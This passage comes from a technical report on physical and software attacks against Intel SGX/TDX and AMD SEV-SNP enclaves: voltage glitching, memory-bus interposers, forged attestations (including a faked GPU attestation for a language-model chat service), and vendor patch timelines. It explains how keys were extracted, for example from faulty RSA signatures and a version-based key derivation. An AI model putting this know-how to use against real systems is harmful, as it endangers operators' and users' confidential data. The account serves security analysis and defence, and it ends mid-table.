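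A processor can leak data through its power use even when attackers cannot read its power meter. When it reaches its power limit, it slows its clock, so data that takes more power can also take more time to process. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack that measures this delay instead of reading the meter. Another attack, Hertzbleed, can recover keys from such delays over a network, according to *SleepWalk*. Making the meter's readings less precise does not prevent the slowdown, because the processor's own power control still uses the accurate values.

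AMD's processors have had a similar meter since the first Zen generation. Lipp and colleagues could use it to tell instructions apart, but only with administrator rights. They thought a hostile operator might be able to attack SEV-SNP in the same way, but did not carry this out.

### Plundervolt and one wrong answer

An attacker can also use the power supply to cause errors. A circuit needs enough voltage to finish each step before the next tick of the processor's clock. If the voltage falls too low, the processor may use a result before it is ready, and one or more bits will be wrong. If the voltage falls further, the machine crashes. Chip makers have narrowed the voltage safety margin over the years to save energy.

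A single wrong signature can be enough to reveal an RSA key, which is built from two secret prime numbers whose product is public. If the primes are 3 and 11, the product is 33. Many programs save time by calculating a signature in two halves, one for each prime, and then combining them. Suppose the correct signature is 8, but an error in the half for 11 turns it into 20. Because the half for 3 was correct, 8 and 20 leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so their difference, 12, must be a multiple of 3. The largest number that divides both 12 and 33 is 3, which is one of the secret primes, and dividing 33 by 3 gives the other. A computer can do the same calculation almost instantly with real primes, which are hundreds of digits long. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton published the principle in 1997.

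Fault attacks traditionally required physical access to the device. In 2017 Tang and colleagues carried one out on a phone from software, by changing the processor's clock speed. They extracted keys from TrustZone, the protected area of the phone's ARM chip. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented control that let an administrator lower the voltage, which reduces heat and saves power. In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this control to attack SGX.

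Plundervolt first tested a program inside an enclave that repeated the same multiplication and would stop only if the answer changed. At normal voltage it would have run forever. When the researchers lowered the voltage, it stopped, with one bit of the answer wrong. They then caused errors in Intel's own RSA and AES code running inside an enclave and reconstructed complete keys from the results. The attack needed administrator rights but no equipment, so any hostile operator could attempt it.

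Unlike Foreshadow, Plundervolt could change an enclave's calculations directly, even if the enclave's program had no bugs. Programs often multiply to work out where in memory to put something, and a wrong product can send secret data outside the enclave or overwrite other data inside it. SGX encrypts enclave memory and checks it for tampering, but neither measure helped, because the error occurred inside the processor, which then encrypted the wrong value and wrote it to memory as usual.

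The researchers reported the flaw to Intel in June 2019, and Intel released a fix that December, which The Hacker News (2019) summarised as locking the voltage to its default settings. An update to the start-up firmware turned off software control of the voltage. Because a hostile operator could skip that update, Intel also changed SGX's attestations to show whether the control was off, and issued new keys so that enclaves on repaired machines could prove their status.

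Murdock and colleagues had considered less drastic repairs and found problems with each. The processor could restore the normal voltage whenever an enclave starts, but all the cores share one supply, so a program on another core could then lower it again. Intel could allow only safe reductions, but the safe limit varies with temperature, speed and age, and even between chips of the same model. The researchers recommended turning off the voltage control but doubted that this fixed the underlying problem, because someone with physical access to the machine might be able to send false commands to the separate chip that supplies the processor's voltage.

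### VoltPillager, the same errors from outside

Some of the same researchers soon did this in *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020), using a device they built for about $30 that connects to the wires between the processor and its voltage regulator. The regulator could not check whether a command came from the processor, so it also carried out commands from the device. An earlier physical attack on SGX, which read signals from the memory wiring, used a signal analyser costing about $170,000.

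The device worked on a machine with every patch for Plundervolt installed and software voltage control disabled. The team used it to repeat the Plundervolt attacks and recover keys from an encryption library and from an unmodified Microsoft sample program, both running in SGX enclaves. The team also found a new kind of error, in which a value written to memory seemed to arrive late, so the next instruction used the old value. The researchers accidentally short-circuited and damaged one of their four motherboards during the work.

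The researchers reported the attack to Intel in March 2020. Intel replied in May that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the issue further. It did not ask them to delay publication.

By then, many people believed that SGX protected them from this kind of attacker. Chen and colleagues cite research projects that relied on it to keep data safe from a cloud company with full access to its own hardware. They also quote Microsoft and the enclave software company Fortanix promising protection against insiders or untrusted providers. Intel's position is consistent with its later refusals to cover attacks on memory wiring, but it is hard to reconcile with SGX's early use for copy protection, since a PC's owner can open the case at any time.

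Intel could block Plundervolt by updating machines already in use, because the attack relied on a software voltage control that Intel had built. It cannot block an attacker who has physical access to the motherboard in the same way, because every processor has to get its power from outside. Chen and colleagues doubted that even encrypting and authenticating the commands sent to the voltage regulator would help, since an attacker could interfere with the regulator's output or replace the regulator. A hostile cloud company could order motherboards with the attack built in.

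Intel's fourth-generation Core chips had a voltage regulator inside the processor package, though Intel later dropped the design. A regulator there is harder for an attacker to reach, but it still depends on an outside supply. Smart cards contain sensors that detect sudden voltage changes, and processors could too, but they would need new hardware. RAPL's meter is too slow to detect these changes reliably, because a disturbance can be over before the next reading.

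Software can offer some protection straight away by doing important calculations twice and comparing the answers. Murdock and colleagues found that the same error was very unlikely to occur twice in close succession. Adding these checks to a short piece of encryption code is manageable, but adding them to a large existing program by hand would take too much effort. They also expected that checking each result would considerably slow programs full of multiplications, such as machine-learning software.

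### Glitching AMD's root of trust

VoltPillager attacked programs running inside enclaves. A voltage attack on AMD chips targeted a lower level, the Secure Processor, which signs the attestations. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin, August 2021) showed that a brief voltage drop could make this processor run software of the attacker's choice.

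When it powers on, the Secure Processor runs a short program fixed in the chip. This program loads a public key from a separate memory chip, checks that the key belongs to AMD, and uses it to check the signature on the rest of the firmware. The team supplied its own key and lowered the voltage while the program was checking it. Most attempts failed or crashed the processor, and a controller restarted it automatically. Occasionally the key wrongly passed the check, and the Secure Processor accepted firmware signed by the researchers.

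The equipment cost about $42. In the final tests, between one in 500 and one in 800 attempts succeeded. A success took 13.5 minutes on average on AMD's first Zen generation and 46.5 minutes on the third. Preparing one of the third-generation machines took less than four hours. The attack worked on all three generations of server chip then available with AMD's enclaves, and the controller was small enough to hide inside a standard server.

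An operator could use the attack directly on a customer's machine. Modified firmware can bypass the customer's ban on debugging and decrypt the virtual machine's memory. Attestation does not reveal this, because the fingerprint in the report covers the customer's software and not the Secure Processor's firmware. In its 2016 description of the technology, AMD had promised that a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre could not access such data.

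The other use of the attack is harder to guard against. With control of the Secure Processor, the researchers extracted the secrets used to derive its attestation keys. Those keys work anywhere, so an attacker can buy an AMD server chip, extract its keys at home and use them against customers in a distant data centre. Cloud companies often move running virtual machines between servers, and SEV-SNP allows a helper program to manage the move and receive the key to the machine's memory. With a forged attestation, an attacker can pass off a hostile helper as genuine and obtain that key, even if the customer's server is physically secure.

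AMD had tied SEV-SNP's attestation keys to the firmware version so that an update would make stolen keys useless. The actual scheme covers several pieces of firmware, but for one piece it works like this:

secret for version v = SHA-384 applied 255 − v times to the chip's original secret

Nobody can practically run SHA-384 backwards, so someone who steals the secret for version 5 can apply the function again to get version 4's secret but cannot get version 6's. But the version number is only a label in the firmware file. The researchers labelled their firmware with the highest possible version, and the chip gave it the secret from which all the others follow. On the third-generation chip, they could then calculate valid keys for every firmware version, including future ones.

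To prove it, they signed their paper's title with the stolen keys, and anyone can check the signatures against AMD's certificates. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement about the attack.

The flawed step is in permanent code, so a firmware update cannot correct it. For future chips, Buhren and Krachenfels proposed deriving each key from a fingerprint of the firmware instead of its version number. Malicious firmware would then get only a key derived from its own contents, which nobody else would trust. But every harmless update would also change the keys. They also thought voltage sensors were promising, but warned that the sensors might miss some disturbances. Researchers have also caused errors with electromagnetic pulses, which do not involve the supply wires.

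### How long the Xbox One held

Games consoles have a long public record of attacks by their owners. A console has to stop its owner from running unauthorised software, even though the owner can open the case and experiment for years. Hackers defeated Microsoft's Xbox 360 with the Reset Glitch Hack, which caused errors by disturbing the processor's reset signal.

Its successor, the Xbox One, did much better. It went on sale in November 2013, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*, and withstood researchers' attempts to break it for more than 12 years. Microsoft was confident enough in the design that one of its security engineers, Tony Chen, explained the defences in a public talk in 2019, as Pure Xbox (2026) recounts. In March 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, a successful voltage attack on the console, at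 the RE//verse conference. TechSpot calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

The Xbox 360 method did not work on the newer console, so Gaasedelen attacked the processor's voltage. He had to build new tools because he could not observe what the chip was doing as it started. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), the attack, called Bliss, causes two errors in succession during start-up. One makes the chip skip setting up its memory protection, and the other makes it jump to data the attacker controls. Like the attack on AMD's Secure Processor, Bliss targets start-up code built into the silicon, so Microsoft cannot fix consoles it has already sold.

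The attack was more time-consuming than expensive. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, finding the right timing took between about 100,000 and several million restarts. Bliss works only on the original model of the Xbox One, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

The Xbox One's record suggests that a chip designed to resist attacks by its owner can do so for years. But that record covers only published attacks, and breaking a console brings a modest reward. Unmitigated Risk makes a similar point about the reward for breaking SGX on home computers, where a successful attacker gained one copy-protection key or one film, which is worth far less than the weights of a leading AI model.

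## TEE.fail and the cheap attacks on memory wiring

Anyone who opens a server's case can reach the wires between the processor and its memory. Intel built its first SGX chips to resist attacks on those wires. When it redesigned SGX for large servers, it traded most of that resistance for more protected memory and higher speed. Researchers have since exploited this weakness to steal the keys used for Intel's attestations, with equipment they say costs less than $1,000.

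### What Intel removed

The original design kept a counter for each block of enclave memory. It changed the counter with every write and used it in the encryption, so the same value was encrypted differently each time the processor wrote it. On every read, the processor checked that nobody had altered the block (an integrity check) or replaced it with an older copy (a replay check).

The counters needed protection too, because an attacker could restore an old block together with its old counter. Intel arranged the counters in a tree in which each level protected the one below, and kept the top level inside the processor. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that each added level multiplies the memory a tree can cover by eight. Each added level also gives the processor one more item to fetch before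 it can verify the data.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who discovered TEE.fail, put the memory limit at 512 megabytes for the older design and 1 terabyte for the server version, which is 2,048 times as much. Each added level of the tree multiplies the memory it covers by eight. Three more levels would cover only 512 times as much, so the tree would have needed four. Each access would then take up to four more trips to memory, although caches would save some of them.

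Early users kept small secrets in enclaves, such as passwords or fingerprint data, and could accept the delay. Cloud customers wanted to put whole applications inside. Intel therefore removed the tree and kept only the encryption, which adds a small delay to each memory access.

Johnson and colleagues listed the protections this gave up. Someone with hardware on the memory wires could now alter or replay enclave memory without detection, although software attackers still could not read, alter or replay it. DDRop, the 2026 attack that makes memory return stale data, depends on this lack of detection. The encryption would keep data secret from a physical attacker only if they saw the encrypted memory once, and not while the data was changing. That covers a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not someone who leaves a device on the wires to record every write.

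Removing the tree also brought back the problem of aliases, where two addresses lead to the same location in memory. An attacker can use one address to get around the protection on the other. The tree had exposed such tampering when the enclave next read the data. In its place, Intel stored a marker with each piece of enclave memory and had trusted firmware search for aliases at start-up. AMD added a similar search only after an attack in 2024 showed that it needed one.

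### What repeated values reveal

Intel's and AMD's server enclaves now both use deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always looks the same as long as the key stays the same. If E stands for the cipher, the two approaches are:

early SGX: encrypted value = E(key, address, counter, value)

server chips: encrypted value = E(key, address, value)

Suppose a bank runs a program in an enclave that decides on loans and writes each decision, yes or no, to the same address. An observer on the wires sees four encrypted writes, which look like K7, K7, Q2 and K7. She cannot decrypt them, but she can tell that the third applicant got a different answer from the other three. If she sent in the first application herself and the bank refused it, she knows that K7 means no and Q2 means yes, and she can read every later decision at that address. With a counter in the encryption,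 the four writes might have looked like K7, Q2, M9 and D4, and she could not have told which decisions were the same.

The observer never finds the encryption key, and a stronger cipher would not help if it were also deterministic. The leak is worst for data with few possible values, which Intel calls "low entropy data" in its account of the attacks.

On older AMD chips, a hostile operator did not need a device to read a virtual machine's encrypted memory. SEV-SNP's ownership table stops the hypervisor from writing to that memory but allows reads, because AMD's designers expected encryption to protect the contents. Researchers used those reads to infer what virtual machines were doing. Asad and colleagues describe AMD's answer, ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted contents. It does not protect the memory wiring, where the encrypted data still travels in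 the same deterministic form.

### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers published four attacks on memory between December 2024 and October 2025. A passive attack only reads what crosses the wires, while an active one changes how the memory responds. DDR5 is the latest generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the one before it.

| Attack | Memory | Products affected | Type | Access needed | Reported cost | What the researchers obtained |
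|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP | Active | Physical access to a memory module, or administrator rights if the module is unlocked | About $10 | Access to protected memory; compromised attestation |
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Passive | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Active | Physical access to the motherboard and privileged software | Under €50 | Secrets from protected memory; ability to corrupt or replay it |
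| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Passive | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

BadRAM exploited how a computer detects the size of its memory. Each memory module carries a chip that reports the module's size to the processor at start-up. A team from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham made this chip report too large a size, as the University of Birmingham describes in *Flaw in computer memory leads to global security fixes*. The processor then assigned addresses to memory that did not exist, and those addresses led to real locations that already had addresses. AMD's ownership table has an entry for each address, so it could not show that two entries referred to the same location.

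AMD treated BadRAM as a flaw and repaired it. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates its severity 5.3 out of 10 and lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC server chips as affected. New firmware checks for aliases at start-up and records the result in the attestation, so a customer can refuse a machine that has not passed. The researchers confirmed that the update works, according to SecurityWeek. AMD may have been more willing to act because some memory modules leave the size chip unlocked. TechRadar's *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed* notes that an attacker might then be able to change it without touching the hardware.

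Battering RAM, from researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham, got around that repair. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the search for aliases. Later, the attacker switches it to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The Battering RAM team thinks the attack leaves no trace. KU Leuven says attackers could reach the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance programmes. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on DDR4, so their results do not cover the newest servers.

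A different group, at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, developed WireTap, which used a passive interposer. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the group used second-hand electronics. The group stole an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Intel's verification software accepted attestations forged with the key.

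The researchers tried the forgeries on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that the network gives to trusted members. They advised such networks to stop admitting unknown operators, which is a large concession for projects meant to let anyone take part.

### How TEE.fail forged attestations

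TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5 and Intel's TDX. According to The Hacker News (2025), the team came from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

SGX and TDX attestations both depend on a small enclave that Intel wrote and signed. This enclave holds a key that Intel has certified for that particular machine, and it uses the key to certify the attestation keys that sign individual reports. Chuang and colleagues recovered the enclave's key by watching the encrypted memory traffic during a single signing operation. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report for software running unprotected on any processor.

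The machine had every current patch, a status Intel's attestation service reports as "UpToDate". Chuang and colleagues believe nobody had previously extracted an attestation key from a TDX machine with that status. Refusing machines with old firmware does not prevent this attack, because the forged report shows the newest version.

The team then tested the forgeries on BuilderNet, a working system that assembles transactions into blocks on the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. BuilderNet uses TDX so that the people who run its machines can't see the transactions in advance. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secret settings, see other people's transactions and trade ahead of them without detection.

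For AI, the more important test involved Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which relies on software in the CPU's enclave to check the GPU's attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications inside TDX. They forged the TDX attestation, then took an attestation from a genuine Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own.

TEE.fail demonstrated this with two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that lets users chat with a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running entirely outside any enclave. A user of the chat service would have received valid-looking proof that nobody could read the prompts, even though the operator could read all of them.

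The attack did not break the Nvidia chip. Gu and colleagues described a weakness in which an intruder breaks into the CPU's virtual machine. This attack went further because it did not require a protected virtual machine to exist.

Intel could try to protect its signing enclave better, for example by rewriting the enclave's code, but other enclaves would still leak. The researchers showed this by taking a key from the enclave of a Secret Network node, without attacking Intel's. That key gave them the master key that all the network's validators share, and with it everything the network was supposed to keep confidential. The network's currency had a market value of $57 million.

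TEE.fail also attacked AMD's fifth Zen generation with ciphertext hiding switched on. The attack extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code is designed so that its timing does not depend on the key, which is the standard defence against side channels, but the memory traffic still revealed the key.

Chuang and colleagues did not report stealing an AMD attestation key. Intel's design keeps its attestation keys in main memory, where a device on the memory wiring can be used to extract them, while AMD's Secure Processor signs attestations itself. Other attacks, including the voltage attack by Buhren and Krachenfels's team, have extracted AMD's attestation keys.

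### Less than $1,000 against $170,000

The earlier estimate of about $170,000 comes from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, in which Lee, Jung and colleagues described their 2020 attack, Membuster. It read unencrypted memory addresses from the wires that carry them, revealing which parts of memory a program was using. Chuang and colleagues call such figures "vastly overestimated". They bought outdated measuring equipment second-hand and assembled their device with simple hand tools, and they think a computer hobbyist could do the same.

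The figure covers only the attack equipment, not the server or the months a skilled team may spend making such an attack work for the first time. The cheap device also monitors just one of the server's 16 memory channels, so the researchers needed control of the operating system to compensate. A technician who could open the case but had no administrator rights could not have repeated the attack.

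An operator already has both kinds of access, and so does a forger who buys a server to attack at home. Even if the true cost were ten or twenty times higher, a company or government that wanted the weights of a leading AI model could easily afford it. The earlier estimate had also influenced how people argued that enclaves were secure. According to Chuang and colleagues, projects that relied on enclaves often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

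### Who has to be trusted with the building

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix the chips. AMD calls Battering RAM "outside the scope of the published threat model" in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and says the same of TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel takes the same position. It also told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so these chips will always be vulnerable.

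Asad and colleagues, whose company sells confidential computing, defend the vendors, arguing that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical access. AMD had said that an attacker could defeat SEV-SNP with a device on the memory wires, and researchers later did this. The design still keeps out hostile software, as AMD promised. Defending against an attacker with tools and unlimited time would take much more expensive hardware, and a guarded building already keeps most such attackers away.

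This is a fair account of AMD's technical documents, and Intel's 2021 paper was equally clear about what the server design would not stop. The same paper explains that cloud companies wanted SGX so they could tell customers, in its words, "you don't have to trust us" with their data. But the company making that offer usually owns the building, so once physical attacks are excluded, it can promise only that its software, and outsiders who break into that software, cannot read the data.

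That smaller promise is still worth something. A hacker who takes over the hypervisor from another continent cannot attach anything to the memory.

It is worth much less when the customer doesn't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found many projects in this situation, including blockchain networks that admit any machine, regardless of location, as long as its attestation looks valid.

Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, rejected the researchers' findings about its system. It said that its existing threat model covered the attacks, so no changes were needed, and that the demonstration ran on a laboratory copy that did not represent the production system. The second point is true and limits what the test proved about BuilderNet in daily use. But if an attack by whoever holds the machine requires no changes, BuilderNet must already have depended on something other than the enclave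 to keep that person honest.

### TEE Anchor and the return of trust

An ordinary attestation identifies the software and the chip but not the chip's location. An attacker can therefore run a machine at home and pass it off as one in a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor*, a 2026 scheme by Ao Sakurai of the Japanese company Acompany, adds the location.

Every processor with a current enclave design has a unique identifier. The organisation that runs a data centre reads the identifier from each of its machines and signs a certificate containing it. A customer checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate. If they match, the organisation has vouched for that machine.

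Checking a chip's identifier against the organisation's list also stops many forgeries. A key stolen with TEE.fail comes with a vendor certificate that ties it to its original chip. If the thief took the key from a machine at home, that chip's identifier will not be on the list. Sakurai argues that the check also limits the diversion attacks that Sardar's team found, since an attacker could send a customer only to another machine that the organisation guards.

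The extra check takes about five milliseconds on Intel machines and needs no new hardware. An organisation can also withdraw its certificate for a compromised machine without waiting for the chip maker.

The scheme does not prevent someone from attaching an interposer to the memory. It assumes that nobody can physically attack the organisation's machines, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who reach them through poor management or a corrupted supply chain. Customers must again trust the organisation's locks, technicians and purchasing department. That may suit a hospital renting servers from a well-known cloud company, but the scheme does not protect anyone who distrusts the organisation itself, because a dishonest operator can sign certificates for machines it has already tampered with.

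Intel and AMD offer similar schemes for their own chips. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its Intel machines, while AMD can issue registered cloud companies signing keys that show which company a machine belongs to. The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads the trust across several independent organisations, which keep a shared list of chips and their locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly evidence, which can include members visiting the machine and attaching tamper-evident tags. This would be harder for a single dishonest operator to cheat, but the tags and visits still have to deter an owner who has the machine to itself between visits.

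Someone could also extract a processor's keys before a cloud company buys the chip. The company would then vouch in good faith for a chip whose attestations that person can forge. Sakurai suggests that organisations use an SGX function to reset the relevant data when they install a machine, and leaves resettable chip identifiers to future work.

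## Repair after a break

Chip makers can repair many enclave flaws with an update, but several companies have to act before it protects a remote customer. The customer must also be able to check that a particular machine has installed the update. If an attacker has already stolen an attestation key, the chip maker has to replace the key too.

### From private report to refused machines

Researchers usually report a flaw to the chip maker privately and agree to an embargo, a period in which both sides keep the flaw secret while the chip maker prepares a repair. Embargoes for processor flaws can last many months. Intel learned of ÆPIC Leak, which exposed SGX keys, in December 2021, eight months before the public did. Downfall, another Intel processor flaw, stayed secret for almost a year. During an embargo, customers keep using vulnerable machines, and anyone else who has found the flaw can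 exploit it.

The chip maker then writes new microcode or firmware. An operating system can load some microcode, but other repairs have to go into the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. Each maker of servers or motherboards prepares its own BIOS, so a BIOS repair also has to wait for that maker. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists, for each chip, how each repair is delivered and whether the attestation system has to change as well. Finally, the operator installs the update and, for a BIOS repair, restarts the machine.

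The remaining steps concern attestation. Intel gives repaired machines new attestation keys and marks the old state as out of date. It calls this "TCB recovery", after the trusted computing base, which is everything an enclave's security depends on. AMD's attestation keys already change with each firmware version.

The verifier, such as the key server that holds an AI company's decryption key, must then refuse machines that still report the old version. StackWarp was a flaw that let a hostile operator corrupt data inside SEV-SNP virtual machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the lowest version number a verifier should accept. AMD released the microcode fix for its third-generation EPYC server chips in July 2025 and the package for BIOS makers in September.

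A verifier that immediately refuses old versions cuts off honest users whose manufacturers are slow to release updates, but one that waits keeps sending secrets to machines with a publicly known flaw. Many services leave this decision to the chip maker by accepting whatever its attestation service marks as trusted.

### SGX.Fail

*How Stuff Gets eXposed* (Stephan van Schaik and others, 2022), better known as SGX.Fail, tracked when popular manufacturers released BIOS updates for six common SGX flaws. Manufacturers typically released an update almost two months after a flaw became public. Some products received the update before the flaw was published, while others received it several months later or never.

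The researchers also tested two services that depended on SGX, one of which was Secret Network, a blockchain that the WireTap and TEE.fail teams attacked again in 2025. Every member's enclave holds the network's shared master key. ÆPIC Leak and a second flaw became public on 9 August 2022, and code for exploiting ÆPIC Leak was freely available. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted. Intel had planned to complete the recovery by March 2023, seven months after the flaws became public.

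The researchers bought a PC with a vulnerable processor, joined the network by following its ordinary instructions and extracted the master key. The key could decrypt every private transaction since the network began, but it gave no general power to steal funds. They signed a message to prove they had the key, then destroyed their copy.

The developers received a warning on 1 October, and three days later the network stopped admitting new machines. But machines that had already joined kept an encrypted copy of the master key on disk, and their owners could extract the key at any later time. The developers estimated that 4 per cent of registered machines were potentially vulnerable. A careful attacker could have avoided being counted, so nobody can be sure the key is still secret. The developers began work on a way to change the key, but a new key would protect only future transactions.

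After the group's report, Intel moved the recovery forward to 29 November for some machines, but popular servers and desktops did not get it until January 2023.

The other service was PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs on a PC. Its maker, CyberLink, accepted machines that Intel's service marked as out of date, because requiring customers to install a BIOS update before watching a film was impractical. On one such machine, the researchers used Foreshadow, by then four years old, to steal the attestation keys. CyberLink's server then sent its disc keys to software running outside any enclave.

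Secret Network relied on a rating that Intel had not yet changed, while CyberLink accepted machines despite a correct warning. Both services let strangers join with their own computers. An AI company that sends weights only to servers it has chosen could insist on current firmware much more easily. It could also follow the researchers' advice to Secret Network and stop admitting machines automatically when a serious flaw becomes public, without waiting for Intel to change its rating.

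### AMD's microcode check

Anyone who can install their own microcode can change how a processor behaves, so AMD signs its microcode and the processor checks the signature before loading it. In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that this check was unsound.

The signature covers a short fingerprint of the microcode. This is safe only if nobody can make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the fingerprint were the sum of the numbers in a file, a forger could change any of them and add one more number to restore the total. Proper hash functions prevent such forgeries. AMD had instead used CMAC, a method for checking messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows that key can forge a file with a matching fingerprint.

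*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's account of the flaw, known as EntrySign. Every AMD processor of the affected type had to contain the same CMAC key, so extracting it from one chip would endanger all the others. The Google team noticed that the key from an old Zen 1 chip was the example key printed in a US government standard. AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

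To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed administrator rights on the machine but no equipment. AMD rates its severity at 7.2 out of 10 and says malicious microcode could reveal and alter the contents of an SEV-SNP virtual machine. Although the original check was in the chip's permanent code, AMD was able to repair the flaw by replacing CMAC with a secure hash function. An update to the Secure Processor installs the new check before the main cores can load any tampered microcode, and a customer can confirm the repair through attestation.

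AMD gave manufacturers the patch in December 2024, and Google made an exception to its disclosure policy to give them more time. On 21 January 2025, Tavis Ormandy of Google noticed that Asus had listed the patch on a public download page. Asus removed the entry within about a day, but people were already discussing how to extract the patch. Ormandy wrote that this was "the first time I've been allowed to see the patch".

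AMD and Google disclosed the flaw on 3 February, 131 days after Google reported it, and Google released the technical details and its tools on 5 March. AMD didn't add Zen 5, its newest generation, to the list of affected products until 7 April. Later that month, motherboard makers were still releasing BIOS updates for it, and one line of laptop chips had no fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug*.

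Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published 14 months after the flaw became public, explains that a machine without the new BIOS cannot load AMD's newer microcode because it cannot verify the new signatures. Updated versions of Linux instead give it the last compatible microcode, from October 2025, so an operator who never installed the BIOS update also misses later microcode repairs. In April 2026, only Ubuntu's newest release had the necessary software, and work on earlier releases was still in progress.

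### The Gemini Lake root key

No update can change a secret burned into a chip's fuses. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted two SGX root keys from Gemini Lake, a consumer chip that Intel sold as Celeron and Pentium. Heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that he had got into a debugging mode normally open only to hardware developers with Intel contracts.

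Intel (2024) replied that Ermolov had physical access to the machines, which lacked current fixes and which their manufacturers had not configured properly. It added that the root key he extracted was still encrypted and, even if decrypted, would endanger only the machine it came from. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* agreed that attackers could not use the keys while they were encrypted.

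On 31 March 2026, Ermolov announced that he had also obtained the chip's "Global Wrapping Key". Intel (2026) explains that this key decrypts a chip's SGX key. If he did obtain it, the encryption Intel had pointed to in 2024 no longer protected the SGX key. Intel again stressed that Ermolov had physical access to outdated machines. It said that the problem affected only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and that TDX was safe.

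There was no embargo, and Intel learned of the extraction from social media on 1 April, according to Intel (2022), an advisory that it revised in April 2026. The advisory attributes the flaw to a "default cryptographic key" in the hardware, which suggests that many chips share the key. Intel promised no further repair. It advised manufacturers to configure their machines correctly and users to prevent unauthorised physical access, and said its attestation service would refer to the advisory.

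The need for physical access is a small obstacle for a forger, who can buy one of these PCs. The danger depends on how many services still accept attestations from such chips. Data centres do not run AI models on these chips, and nobody has shown the same extraction on Intel's current server chips.

### A root secret from an AMD server chip

In May 2026, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, exposed a similar secret on Milan, AMD's third-generation EPYC server processor and the first with SEV-SNP. The attack required full administrator control, including the ability to replace the machine's stored firmware, but no physical access.

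Their attack combined two flaws. The first is in Milan's start-up code, which checks the signature on encrypted firmware but not the decrypted result, so someone who interferes with the decryption can run other code. AMD had announced this flaw in 2021 without technical details, and repaired it partly by raising the firmware's version number. An operator can still install the old firmware and exploit the flaw, but the chip then gets only the old version's attestation key, which a careful verifier rejects. Shen and Qin found this repair sound against the first flaw alone.

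The second flaw defeated it. Milan's firmware cannot read the fuses that hold the root secret, but it can change them, and the researchers used this to work out the secret. They could then sign attestations for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released. Buhren and Krachenfels's team had obtained the same secret in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage. Milan also had an error check that would have hindered one of Shen and Qin's two methods, but AMD had left it off.

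Shen and Qin reported the first flaw on 6 January and the second on 8 April. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first "a legacy attack that was previously mitigated in 2021". Shen and Qin say AMD replied that the second flaw needed no action because an attacker would have to exploit the first one beforehand.

AMD is right that the second flaw depends on the first, but a hostile operator can always exploit the first on Milan because the operator chooses which firmware to install. The 2021 repair made old firmware recognisable, but an operator with the root secret can sign a false report that shows new firmware. The later Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of the attack. Shen and Qin tested only Milan, so they did not establish whether the fuses of newer chips have the same weakness.

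### Three classes of damage

The breaks since 2018 fall into three classes according to what it takes to restore security.

| What restores security | Breaks | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
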